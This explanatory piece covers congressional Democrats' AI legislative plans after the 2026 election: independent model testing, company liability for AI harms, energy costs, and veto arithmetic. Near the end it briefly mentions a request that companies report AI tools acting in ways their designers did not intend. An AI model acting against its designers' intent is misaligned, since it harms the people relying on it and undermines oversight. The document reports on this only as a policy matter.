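Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Three days after the election, Reuters reported that they planned bills on the electricity costs of data centers, independent testing of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm. Claims Journal carries the full report, by Courtney Rozen, as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

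Trahan's deputy chief of staff said Trahan would pursue two bills. One would have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. The other would clarify that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways. The description does not specify whether injured people would have to prove a defect, which was also unclear in her October draft.

Democrats had other AI priorities that may have ranked above liability. Schumer, who expected to become majority leader again, named protection from higher energy costs as a priority. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wanted to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations" that would also encourage innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI companies. These plans are compatible but would compete for the same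 committee and floor time. The AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor in 2027 because Durbin did not run for reelection.

Trump would still be president, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected his administration to strongly oppose new rules. If he vetoed a liability bill, overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted, so the bill would need support from many Republicans.

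Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thought legislation was much more likely than people expected. He told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass each year. But Republicans failed to attach preemption to the defense bill in 2025, and a broad right to sue AI companies could meet similar resistance.

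Committee control also lets Democrats require executives to testify. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had already called for AI executives to do so under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had asked five companies to describe their security practices and report any cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. The answers could help the sponsors of a liability bill decide which harms to cover.

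Democrats will also be able to schedule a markup of a liability bill and send it to the floor without any Republican votes in committee. If they do so in 2027, Republican control of the committees will seem a more important reason that the AI LEAD Act stalled. Trump's veto power will not explain their inaction if they leave liability bills in committee again, as they did in the Senate in 2023 and 2024.
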